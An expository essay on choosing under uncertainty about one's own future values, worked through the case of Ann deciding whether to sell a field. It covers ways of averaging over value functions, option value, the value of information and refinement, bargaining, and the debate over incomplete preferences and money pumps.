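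- Standard: rate the whole option by each value function, then average the ratings. V(a) = Σ C(v) × v(a), summed over the value functions.
- Ex post: rate each possible outcome by each value function, then average over all the pairs. V(a) = Σ a(x) × C(v) × v(x), summed over outcomes and value functions.
- Ex ante: combine both kinds of uncertainty into one value prospect pₐ for the option, rate it by each value function and average the ratings. V(a) = Σ C(v) × v(pₐ).
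- Reverse: take each outcome x in turn, form the value prospect pₓ that reflects only the uncertainty about how good x is, and average the ratings of these prospects. V(a) = Σ a(x) × C(v) × v(pₓ), summed over outcomes and value functions.

The standard and reverse methods are both hybrids. The standard method treats the values as settled and the facts as still open, and the reverse method does the opposite. In the lottery example, the standard and ex ante methods give 37.5, while the ex post and reverse methods give 50.

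Another example in the paper separates all four. It again has two equally credible value functions, but now both are averse to risk and value an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1. The first option has a known outcome, worth 4 on one function and 0 on the other. The second has two equally likely outcomes, one worth 4 on both functions and one worth 0 on both.

| | Standard | Ex post | Ex ante | Reverse |
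|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcome, disputed value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown outcome, agreed values | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The standard method, which most of the literature takes for granted, thus penalises risk about facts but not risk about values. That seems hard to justify for someone who is certain that risk aversion is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian call a method impartial about risk if it adopts the risk attitude of the value functions the person finds credible. They leave the defence of this principle to other work, but only the ex ante method satisfies it here for both kinds of risk.

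MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour averaging over facts and values together, which leads to the ex post result. They regard caution about risk as a matter of rationality, not as part of a moral theory, so they give no weight to a person's credence in a more cautious rule. This is consistent, but I find it hard to accept as a complete answer for someone who is uncertain how much risk she ought to impose on others.

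By Dietrich and Jabarian's theorem, the methods always agree if and only if the person is certain that the correct value function averages. They then add up the same products in a different order. But if a function v rates an option differently from the average value of its outcomes, then averaging over those outcomes before or after applying v changes the result by

C(v) × [v(a) − Σ a(x) × v(x)].

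For the risk-averse function in the lottery example, this is ½ × (25 − 50) = −12.5, which is the difference between 37.5 and 50. With a credence of q in that function, the lottery is worth 50 − 25q under the standard method, so it is better than the sure 40 only if q is below 0.4.

This theorem assumes that the value functions already have a common scale. If we have to construct one, the order can matter even when every function averages. MacAskill and colleagues report an example from Christian Tarsney, in which we can again replace the moral theories with Ann's functions. Suppose Ann has three deals to choose from, and their value by the land function depends on whether the field will flood:

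| | Credence | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income function | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Land function, flood | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Land function, no flood | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If Ann first averages the land function over the chance of a flood, it gives the three deals values of 8, 10 and 12. Equalising the variances then makes the gaps between these values five times as large, and deal C wins because the land function has 5/9 of her credence. If she then learns that the field will not flood if she comes to care about the land, her credences become 4/7 for the income function and 3/7 for the land function. Deal A now wins, even though she has just ruled out a case in which A was the best deal. If she had instead averaged the original numbers over all three rows at once, A would have won both times.

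### The impartial observer and the original position

If Harsanyi's impartial observer has a probability pᵢ of being person i, and that person's utility function is uᵢ, he rates an option by

U(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + …

This looks like the standard method with persons in place of value functions. Harsanyi was especially interested in the case where the probabilities are equal, since this makes the observer impartial. Someone unsure of her values has no such reason to treat them as equally likely. (His better-known aggregation theorem also leads to a weighted sum, but its weights are not probabilities.)

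Another difference Dietrich and Jabarian point to is that Harsanyi uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the utility of a lottery is always the average utility of its outcomes. They agree with Amartya Sen's objection that such a function is only one of many ways to represent a person's ranking and need not measure how good things are for her. They note that Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra proved a more general version of Harsanyi's theorem in 2010, in which the observer may transform each person's utilities before averaging them.

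The lottery illustrates this disagreement. Suppose the risk-averse function averages the square roots of the possible sums and then squares the result. It rates a sure 40 at 40, and the lottery at (½ × 0 + ½ × 10)² = 25, as before. Someone who holds it ranks lotteries exactly as if she maximised the expected square root of the money. Harsanyi would therefore use the square root as her utility function and leave out the squaring.

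On Harsanyi's approach, both functions average over outcomes, so the order of averaging no longer matters. But the functions no longer agree about sure sums, so we need a new scale. If we multiply the square roots by 10, the functions agree at 0 and at 100. The lottery is then worth 50 on both, while the sure 40 is worth 40 on one and about 63 on the other, an average of 51.6, so the sure 40 is better. If we multiply by 7, the lottery is slightly better, with an average of 42.5 against 42.1, so the verdict again depends on the scale.

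John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, a situation he called the original position. He rejected Harsanyi's averaging in favour of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. Applied to Ann's possible values, maximin rules out the sale, because the worst result of selling is −6 and the worst result of keeping the field is 0. Maximin still rules out the sale if we multiply the land function by any positive number.

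However, maximin depends on where we put the zero. If we add 7 to every number in the land function, it values keeping the field at 7 and selling it at 1. The income function still values keeping the field at 0, so that is the worst result of keeping it. The worst result of selling is now 1, so maximin recommends the sale. Adding 7 doesn't change Ann's expected gain, because it raises the value of both options equally. Ann can therefore average by comparing only the sizes of gains and losses across her value functions, but to use maximin she also has to judge whether keeping the field would be equally good by both.

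## Waiting, and learning what one values

So far Ann has had to sell now or not at all. Suppose instead that the buyer leaves the offer open, at no cost to anyone, until she knows what she cares about. She can then sell if she wants income and keep the field if she cares about the land.

| | Ann comes to want income | Ann comes to care about the land | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sell | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
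| Sell now | Ann +10, Ben +5 | Ann −6, Ben +5 | Ann +2, Ben +5 |
| Wait, then decide | Ann +10, Ben +5 | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann +5, Ben +2.5 |

Waiting raises Ann's expectation from 2 to 5 because she avoids the sale in the one case where she would regret it. But Ben's expectation falls from 5 to 2.5 because the sale now has only an even chance of happening, so waiting is not a Pareto improvement on selling now. Waiting is a Pareto improvement on never selling, because both gain if Ann comes to want income and neither loses if she comes to care about the land.

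Ann can know that waiting is better for her without a common scale. If we multiply her land function by k, selling now is worth 5 − 3k and waiting is worth 5, so waiting is better for every positive k. The scale does matter if waiting makes the sale less valuable to her. If a later sale would be worth 6 instead of 10, waiting is worth 3, which is better than selling now only if k is above 2/3.

Ann could also compensate Ben. Suppose a payment is worth as much to him as it is to her when she wants income, and she promises him 5.5 if the sale goes ahead later. Ben then expects ½ × 10.5 = 5.25 and Ann expects ½ × 4.5 = 2.25, so both do better than they would from a sale now. She has to commit to this in advance, because once she knows she wants income, she would rather keep the 5.5.

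### Choosing a menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. He assumed that a menu is always at least as good as a shorter version of itself, and allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. With some further mild axioms, the person ranks menus as if each menu x had the value

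V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the sum is over possible tastes s and the maximum is over the items b on the menu. In other words, a menu is worth the sum, over possible tastes, of its best item. The formula has no separate probabilities, so we have to include Ann's 1/2 in her utilities. Selling then has a value of 5 for the income taste and −3 for the land taste, and keeping has a value of 0 for both. The menu "sell" is worth 2, the menu "keep" is worth 0, and the menu "sell or keep" is worth 5 + 0 = 5.

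Someone certain of her later tastes would value a menu exactly as much as its best item. So someone who strictly prefers having both options to having either one alone must be uncertain about her later tastes. We can infer this even if she has never listed the tastes she might have, which is an advantage over the standard treatment, which starts from such a list.

However, the tastes in Kreps's formula are not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. There are three dishes, and either of these sets of tastes would explain her choices:

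| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second dish | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third dish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the s tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 with the t tastes. Both sets of tastes imply the same ranking of menus, although the person is always indifferent between two of the dishes under the s tastes and never under the t tastes.

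Menus that contain lotteries can separate the s tastes from the t tastes. Suppose a menu offers a choice between the first dish and a lottery with an even chance of the second or third. Adding a lottery with an even chance of the first or second dish leaves the menu's value at 5 with the s tastes, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 with the t tastes. Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of tastes is essentially unique if menus can contain lotteries and every later taste satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

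As in the standard treatment, this doesn't separate how likely a taste is from how much it counts. Ahn and Sarver identify both by combining a person's choice of menus with her later choices from them, if she anticipates those choices correctly. How often she picks each item then shows how probable each taste is. Ann will decide about the field only once, so an observer would have to estimate these frequencies from the choices of people like her.

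Menus also make it possible to use Savage's framework, which Ann's reversal between income and land seemed to rule out. Nehring (1999) applies Savage's axioms to acts that yield a menu in each state. If the states describe only facts about the outside world, a person's uncertainty about their own tastes is reflected in how they value menus.

### Conserving something for people with unknown tastes

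Keeping options open seems especially important when a decision is irreversible and the people who will live with it aren't yet born. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, modelled a society that uses up a fixed stock of something like oil. It gets utility u(c) from using an amount c, and discounts later utility. At some unknown date, its utility function changes permanently to (1 + α)u with probability q, or to (1 − β)u with probability 1 − q. The expected factor is

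Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ = 1, the best plan is the same as if preferences were certain never to change. If the date of the change is known, society should use less at the start when Γ is above 1 and more when it is below 1. In this model, the possibility that later people will value the resource more is therefore a reason to conserve it only if they will value it more on average.

A simplified version with two generations shows why. The stock is 1, u(c) = √c, and there is no discounting. The planner's choice depends only on the average of the factor that multiplies the later generation's utility. If the factor is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal chances, its average is 1, so the planner maximises √c + √(1 − c) and gives each generation half. If the factor is 1 or 3 with equal chances, its average is 2, so the planner maximises √c + 2√(1 − c) and leaves 4/5 of the stock to the later generation.

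Uncertainty alone gives Ann a reason to wait, because she will act differently depending on what she learns. If the sale were certain to be worth +2 to her, she would gain nothing by waiting. When it is worth either +10 or −6, the average is still +2, but she gains 3 by waiting. In the oil model, by contrast, learning the factor is useless because multiplying u by it doesn't change the best way to use the remaining stock.

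The second version of the model is closer to Ann's case. Society now also gets utility from the stock itself, as with a forest, and only this part of its utility may rise or fall. The later generation would preserve more of the forest if its value has risen and less if it has fallen. Beltratti and colleagues show that society should not use everything while it waits to learn which. The amount it preserves lies between what it would preserve after a rise and after a fall. This may be more or less than if preferences never changed, and is less when the probability of a rise is low enough. They found symmetric uncertainty hard to analyse in this version, so they established their broad conclusion that uncertainty alone gives no motive to conserve only for the first version.

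They also discuss the related idea of option value, which the economist Claude Henry defined as what a person would pay to be able to decide with full information instead of at the outset. Ann's option value is 3, the difference in utility between waiting and selling now.

The factors in the oil model depend on a common scale between generations, which the generations' choices about oil could not reveal. Conservation is also not a Pareto improvement in this model, because the earlier generation gives up consumption for the later one. The planner accepts the earlier generation's loss because the total is higher.

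### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower a person's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof compares choosing an act a after seeing evidence e with choosing before:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) = max EU(a).

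The person picks the best act for each piece of evidence on the left side, but a single act for all of them on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because she could ignore the evidence and choose the same act regardless. It is larger if the evidence has some chance of making a different act strictly better.

Suppose Ann can get a hint about her later values before deciding. If the hint will move her credence in income values to either 0.6 or 0.4, selling will be worth either 3.6 or 0.4. She would sell in both cases, so the hint is worth nothing. If it will move her credence to 0.8 or 0.2, selling will be worth 6.8 or −2.8. She would sell only in the first case, so the hint raises her expectation from 2 to ½ × 6.8 = 3.4.

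Hints about one's own values are often vague. After a long walk across the field, Ann may feel more attached to it without having learned anything she could state as a fact. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to people who update on uncertain evidence of this kind.

The theorem also assumes that the person updates her credences coherently, that she expects to choose the best act by the updated credences, and that gathering the information doesn't change what she is trying to find out. The philosopher Schwarz discusses how the proof fails without the last assumption in a version of Newcomb's problem, where someone has filled a box or left it empty according to a prediction of the agent's choice. An agent who is sure that she won't look inside may be almost certain that the box is full, but the odds would be different if she did look.

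This matters for Ann because waiting might affect her values. If another year on the land would reduce her chance of wanting income from 1/2 to 1/10, waiting is worth only 1/10 × 10 = 1, less than selling now. The theorem also doesn't cover Ben. With the stronger hint, his expectation falls to 2.5, as it does when Ann waits for full information.

### Refining values

Good's theorem assumes a fixed list of acts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider people who divide an act into more specific ones as they think about what matters to them. They use a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In this Jeffrey–Bolker framework, unlike Savage's, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each can have both a probability and a utility. The utility of a proposition A is an average over the ways it could be true:

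U(A) = P(S₁ | A)U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A)U(A and S₂) + …

Preferences must be complete and transitive, and the value of "A or B" must lie between the values of A and B if A and B are mutually exclusive. Two more axioms concern equally probable propositions and continuity. The framework also lets one divide any proposition further, so it always has room for distinctions nobody has considered yet.

Refinement means dividing an act A into two more specific acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". The person doesn't know in advance what utilities u₁ and u₂ she will assign to them, or what probabilities p₁ and p₂. London and Mohseni make two assumptions about her expectations:

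- Reflection: the present value of A equals the value she expects it to have after refinement, so U₀(A) is the expectation of (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂).
- Refinement uncertainty: she is unsure what she will find, with a continuous probability distribution, so the chance that u₁ and u₂ are exactly equal is zero.

They prove that refining her best act then raises her expected utility. Before refinement, the expected utility of A is the average of u₁ and u₂, weighted by how likely she is to carry out A in each way. Afterwards, she can choose the way with the higher utility.

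Suppose Ann, who values the sale at 2, realises she could sell with or without a rule against ploughing the meadow. She expects that on reflection one version will be worth 6 and the other −2, but she can't yet say which. If she sells without reflecting, she thinks she is equally likely to pick either, so the sale is still worth 2 on average. If she reflects first, she can choose the version worth 6. (The probabilities here are not continuous, but the reasoning is the same.) If each round of refinement loses her a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next expected gain outweighs that loss.

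For this to work, Ann must be able to carry out the more specific acts. We can divide "sell" into "sell and come to want income", worth 10, and "sell and come to care about the land", worth −6. If she could choose between these, she would pick the first and expect 10. But she can't choose her later values. She can only wait to learn them, which gives her an expectation of 5. The theorem therefore applies to learning that reveals new options, but not to every distinction that matters to her.

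London and Mohseni extend the idea to someone with two values and no rate of exchange between them, a situation that the philosopher Isaac Levi studied. A is better by one value and not-A by the other. Refinement may reveal a version of A that is best by both. If Ann finds a way to sell that is worth +7 by the income function and +1 by the land function, she can prefer it to keeping the field without a common scale. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving the dilemma in this way, but they assume that such an option is among the possible discoveries.

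### The orange

Reflection can also help two people at once. In an example that London and Mohseni adapt from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and both claim it. Each can cooperate and divide the orange, or compete for all of it. Each expects to do equally well either way, and both think that whatever one gains, the other loses.

Before acting, the arborist and the baker think about why they want the orange. The arborist wants the seeds inside the fruit, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. They now see two specific ways to divide the orange. Giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both than they expected cooperating to be, while the reverse is worse for both. If dividing the orange was worth 0 to each before, these options might be worth +3 and −3 to each. The average is still 0, as reflection requires,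 but they can now agree on the better option.

London and Mohseni prove a theorem about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each of two players has two acts, and in the only equilibrium both players randomise. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.) One player then divides one of her acts into two versions, whose payoffs differ from the original ones by small random amounts that are continuous, independent and zero on average. According to the theorem, both players' expected payoffs rise in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

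The argument works for the player who refines. Her expected gain is positive because she can choose the version that is better for her, and the larger of two independent quantities that each average zero is positive on average. But in the proof, the other player's expected gain is zero to first order, because the first player chooses between the versions without regard to the other's payoff. London and Mohseni argue that the gains must be shared because the first player would otherwise want to deviate. This does not follow, since a player who receives more than she could guarantee herself has no reason to deviate. Choosing the best equilibrium doesn't help either, since a small change of this kind almost always leaves only one equilibrium.

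The second player can even lose. Suppose the first player receives 3 or 0 from the act she will refine, depending on what the second player does, and 0 or 1 from her other act. Without refinement, the second player's expected payoff is −0.75. Suppose refinement raises or lowers each of the second player's two payoffs from the refined act by 0.4, independently and with equal probability, and barely changes the first player's payoffs. The second player's equilibrium payoffs in the four possible cases are −0.65, −0.85, −0.81 and −0.71, which average about −0.755. Her loss is tiny, but it means the theorem does not establish a Pareto improvement in expectation.

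The assumption that the changes are independent can also fail. London and Mohseni mention chess and poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players distinguish their moves.

### A new bargain or an improved one

London and Mohseni's last theorem concerns the Nash bargaining solution. Two parties divide a single resource, and each party's utility rises with its share at a steady or falling rate. They then discover that the resource has two parts, which they can divide separately. Each party's utility becomes a weighted sum of what it gets from the two parts. London and Mohseni prove that both parties expect to gain from this refinement if they are independently uncertain about what they will find, satisfy reflection, and may turn out to weight the parts differently.

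The orange example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose the arborist gives the fruit a weight of 0.9 and the rind 0.1, the baker has the opposite weights, and the utility each gets from a part is proportional to their share of it. Splitting both parts equally gives each a utility of 0.5, while giving each the whole of the part they value more raises it to 0.9. According to another result in the paper, the product of the parties' gains increases as their weights diverge.

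But the proof has a gap. London and Mohseni point out that the old division remains available after refinement, and infer that neither party can do worse in the new bargain. The Nash solution guarantees only that the product of the parties' gains doesn't fall. For example, moving from gains of 0.5 each to gains of 0.7 and 0.4 raises the product but leaves one party worse off.

One party can also lose on average. Suppose Ann and Ben divide a sum of money, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Ben's utility is his share. Ann's utility from a share x will be either x or √x, with equal probability.

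1. If they bargain before she knows which, the product is ½(x + √x)(1 − x). It is largest when Ann gets about 41% and Ben 59%.
2. If they bargain afterwards and her utility is x, each gets half.
3. If her utility turns out to be √x, she gets a third and Ben gets two thirds.

When Ann learns what she values, her expected utility rises from 0.525 to 0.539, but Ben's expected share falls from 59.0% to 58.3%. Suppose the money also has two parts, perhaps cash today and cash next year, and Ann and Ben weight them almost equally. Trading one part for the other would help both a little, but if their weights are close enough, Ben's gain from the trade would be too small to offset his loss. This remains true if the probabilities are spread very slightly to make them continuous, so the theorem's conditions do not guarantee that both parties gain.

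The parties can avoid the problem by making the old agreement binding unless both consent to replace it. The old division, rather than zero, is then the fallback when they bargain again, so each party gets at least what that division turns out to be worth. By reflection, this is on average what they originally expected it to be worth. If they can also trade one part for another to mutual advantage, both expect to gain from refinement, which makes it a Pareto improvement in expectation.

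### When later values are more than clearer versions of present ones

The Reflection principle rules out expecting one's valuations to shift in a particular direction. Suppose Ann expects that thinking about the sale will lower her valuation of every version by 5. The versions worth 6 and −2 become worth 1 and −7, so the best she can do afterwards is 1, compared with the 2 she expects now. If the shift were only 3, the best version would be worth 3, and thinking about the sale would still seem worthwhile. An expected fall can therefore cancel the benefit of having more options, but it doesn't always do so.

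Ann's response to such a shift should depend on whether she trusts it. If she expects reflection to correct an error, she should already value the sale at 2 − 5 = −3. Keeping the field, worth 0, is then her best option for now, and reflection raises her expectation to 1. If she expects the shift only because thinking about money makes her gloomy, she has no reason to adopt the lower figure now or to treat the later figures as a measure of what she gains. The theorem supports reflection when a person already regards her later judgement as better than her present one.

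London and Mohseni distinguish refinement from experiences that transform a person's values. In their cases of refinement, people work out more precisely what their existing commitments require in a particular choice. The arborist, for example, wanted to propagate the tree all along. In Ann's original problem, however, she will come to hold one of two different sets of values, and neither has to be a clearer version of what she cares about today.

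The advice to wait can fail for this reason. Suppose Ann already cares about the land for its own sake but knows that she may stop caring. By her present values, never selling is worth 0 and selling is worth −6, even in a future where she wants the money. If she waits, there is an even chance that she will sell, so waiting is worth ½ × (−6) = −3 by those values. She would therefore rather not have the option to sell later.

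Kreps's model cannot represent this preference, because he assumes that a longer menu is never worse. Dekel and colleagues drop that assumption to include people who prefer to commit themselves, for example to avoid temptation. Ann might restrict the deed today so that nobody, including herself, can sell the field later. Waiting would have been a Pareto improvement according to the values she comes to hold, but not according to those she holds when she signs.

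## Requiring an improvement under every possible value

One response to value uncertainty is to require that a change be an improvement under every possible value, meaning that it is no worse by any possible value function of any party and better by at least one. We can apply this test without settling Ann's credences or her scale. Selling the field now fails because it is worth −6 by Ann's land function. Leaving the offer open until she knows what she wants passes when compared with never selling, provided we judge each outcome by the values she then holds.

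The test still allows averaging over uncertain facts. Ben can count his expected 5 as a gain because he is unsure only about whether the buyer will pay. If the test also excluded every change that might turn out badly for someone, hardly any would pass.

### Why the test needs no credences and no scale

Suppose a change is worth d₁ by the first possible value function, d₂ by the second, and so on. Give the functions weights w₁, w₂, … that are zero or more and add up to 1. The weighted gain is

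w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

It is at least zero for every choice of weights if and only if each of the d's is at least zero:

1. If no d is negative, the weighted gain is a sum of terms that are all zero or more.
2. If some d is negative, putting all the weight on that function makes the weighted gain negative.

Step 2 also works if every function must have positive weight, because a weight close enough to 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1. The weights can stand for credences, scales or both combined. Changing the unit of a value function never changes the sign of its d. For Ann, if w is the weight of the income function, the weighted gain is 10w − 6(1 − w), which is negative whenever w is below 3/8.

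The drawback of this test is that the likelihood of a value function doesn't affect the result. If Ann were 99.9% sure that she would come to want income, the sale would still fail the test. And if one possible value function is the exact reverse of another, only changes that are neutral under both can pass. Anyone who uses the test therefore still needs credences to decide which value functions are too far-fetched to count.

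### Admissible options and incomplete preferences

Keeping the field fails the test too, because by the income function it is worth 10 less than selling. So the sale's failure doesn't mean Ann should keep the field. The test leaves the two options unranked, and she still has to choose between them.

London and Mohseni describe Levi's procedure for working out what someone in this position may choose. The person identifies the values that bear directly on the choice and considers every possible weighting of them. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one weighting. If several options are admissible, she uses second-order values to choose among them, and if those conflict too, she repeats the procedure. For example, Ann might prefer the admissible option that is easier to undo, and so keep the field.

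Suppose Ann could also lease the field:

| | By the income function | By the land function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Sell | +10 | −6 |
| Lease | +4 | −3 |

Keeping is best if w is below 3/8 and selling is best if w is above it, so both are admissible. The lease is never best, because it beats keeping only if w is above 3/7, and selling is then better still. Neither keeping nor selling is better than the lease by both functions, so comparing the options two at a time would not rule it out. But a lottery with a 45% chance of selling and a 55% chance of keeping is worth +4.5 and −2.7, which is better than the lease by both functions. If the lease's loss by the land function were only 2, the lease would be admissible.

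Levi thought a person might lack a single weighting because she has no time to work one out, or because no unique rate of exchange exists. London and Mohseni add a moral reason. On Kantian theories, it is wrong to put a price on a person even if one could calculate it.

Economists model the same situation with incomplete preferences, which violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's Completeness axiom. In a multi-utility model, a person has a set of utility functions, and one option is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much utility under every function in the set. According to Xia's *Optimal Consumption—Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Aumann first tried to drop Completeness from expected utility theory in 1962, and Dubra and colleagues introduced the version that uses a set of expected utilities in 2004. Xia's simplest illustration is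 an investor who likes high returns and dislikes variance, but does not know how much he dislikes it. He can rule out any portfolio if another offers a higher expected return with no more variance. That still leaves a range of portfolios, and his preferences give him no reason to pick one over another.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Someone who still has no preference after the dollar is added has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Ann has such a gap under the strict test, because she still has no preference between selling and keeping if the buyer raises the price so that the sale is worth +11 and −5.

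### Accepting a range of scales

Ann may be able to narrow down her scale without knowing it exactly. With credences of 1/2, her expected gain from the sale is 5 − 3k, where k multiplies the land function. If she is sure that k lies between 0.5 and 1.5, her expected gain is between 0.5 and 3.5, so the sale passes on every scale she accepts. If she is sure only that k lies between 1 and 2, her expected gain is between −1 and 2, so the sale fails.

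Ann needs to check only the ends of the range, because the gain changes steadily with k. Xia expects that an investor who is unsure how much attention a luxury deserves relative to a necessity can likewise check only the two utility functions at the boundary of the possible ones. Ann can treat her credence p in income values the same way. The gain becomes 10p − 6k(1 − p), so the worst case combines the lowest credence with the highest scale. If p may be as low as 0.4 and k as high as 1.1, the worst case is +0.04 and the sale just passes. If k may be as high as 1.2, the worst case is −0.32 and the sale fails.

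Allowing a limited range of values for k settles more cases than the strict test, which allows every positive k. It also doesn't require Ann to invent a single value, as the ordinary average does. But someone has to justify the ends of the range. The result for this sale depends only on whether the upper end is above 5/3, and Ann may find that as hard to judge as k itself.

### Two trades

Unanimity has a cost even when everyone accepts the list of possible values. Suppose an agent with two value functions will receive one of two offers, each with a probability of 1/2:

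| | First value function | Second value function |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | +3 | −1 |
| Second trade | −1 | +3 |
| Refuse whichever is offered | 0 | 0 |
| Accept whichever is offered (expected) | +1 | +1 |

An agent who accepts a trade only if every value function favors it refuses both trades and gains nothing. But before the offer arrives, the policy of accepting whichever trade is offered has an expected value of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = +1 under each function. The policy is therefore an improvement under every possible value, although neither trade is. This result doesn't require the functions to share a common scale.

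Whether accepting both trades is an improvement under both functions depends on how likely each trade is. If the first has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, accepting both is worth +2.2 by the first function and −0.2 by the second. The agent can correct this by tossing a coin and accepting the first trade only on heads. The policy is then worth 0.8 × ½ × 3 − 0.2 = +1 by the first function and −0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 by the second.

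### Committees and contracts

Several AI safety researchers have debated whether this drawback would lead an agent to give up incomplete preferences. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. Nobody can get it to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, so its preferences seem fine at first.

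Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Ann's committee has two members, one for income and one for land. It would also refuse to buy the field back after a sale, because that would be worth −10 by the income function. The outcome therefore depends on whether Ann owns the field at the start. Wentworth thought financial markets worked like this, with every trader holding a veto over changes to their own wealth.

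Four years later he had changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them share a pizza and will get a few chances to exchange it for another, chosen at random:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, which would make him worse off by 1 and David better off by 2. David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, which would make him worse off by 1 and John better off by 2. So they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. These are the two trades again. John and David can get the benefit of both by signing a contract in advance that has each give up one veto.

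If one of the moves would come up more often than the other, they can randomise the contract. Suppose the move John dislikes would come up with probability 0.1 and the one David dislikes with probability 0.3, and ignore any effect of one on the other. If both always give up their vetoes, David expects 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.1. If David's promise binds him with a probability of only 1/3, each expects +0.1. Anchovy is then as likely as before, and the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni.

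Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can gain in this way whenever it prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and some third option C. Ann meets this condition because she prefers the sale at +11 and −5 to the sale at +10 and −6, and cannot rank either against keeping the field. Preferences that never meet the condition can be represented by a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, by contract or by changing themselves.

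They present this as a sketch and list several gaps. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that appeals to both. The argument also assumes that the members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and that the right offers have a positive chance of coming up. Ann's sale is a single offer with no second trade to balance it, so no contract between her two value functions would make selling now worthwhile for both.

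### What incomplete preferences require

Thornley had already argued that incomplete preferences don't expose anyone to a sure loss. The opposing argument relies on a money pump, a series of choices in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) examines such arguments for the view that rational preferences conform to expected utility theory.

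In the money pump against Ann's incomplete preferences, the buyer first offers the higher price, and she turns it down. He then offers the lower price, and she accepts. Her preferences allow both choices, but she has sold for less than she could have got, which is worse according to both functions.

Thornley replies that nothing forced the agent to accept the second offer. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After refusing the higher price, she refuses the lower one too. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms assume Completeness, so they also do not settle whether incomplete preferences are irrational.

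This policy protects Ann from ending up with less than she has turned down, but it doesn't secure the +1 in the two-trades example. An agent can follow it and still refuse both trades. Incomplete preferences don't require the agent to refuse, though. It has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both. The refusals come from the committee's additional rule that nothing changes without unanimity.

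Wentworth and Lorell give a good argument against vetoing trades one at a time, but it does not show that incomplete preferences are irrational. An agent can keep such preferences and still accept both trades by applying the strict test to whole policies. Its behaviour may then look as if it had settled on weights for its value functions, for reasons the theorem on Pareto-optimal policies makes precise.

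The Never Worse Principle, discussed in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, conflicts with judging policies this way. It says that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Whichever trade comes up, the agent has no preference between accepting and refusing it, so refusing never does worse, and the principle implies that the agent shouldn't prefer the policy of accepting. But the paper argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys this principle will violate Transitivity, and that the resulting money pump is more serious than the one against incompleteness. That gives defenders of the strict test a reason to drop the principle and take the +1.

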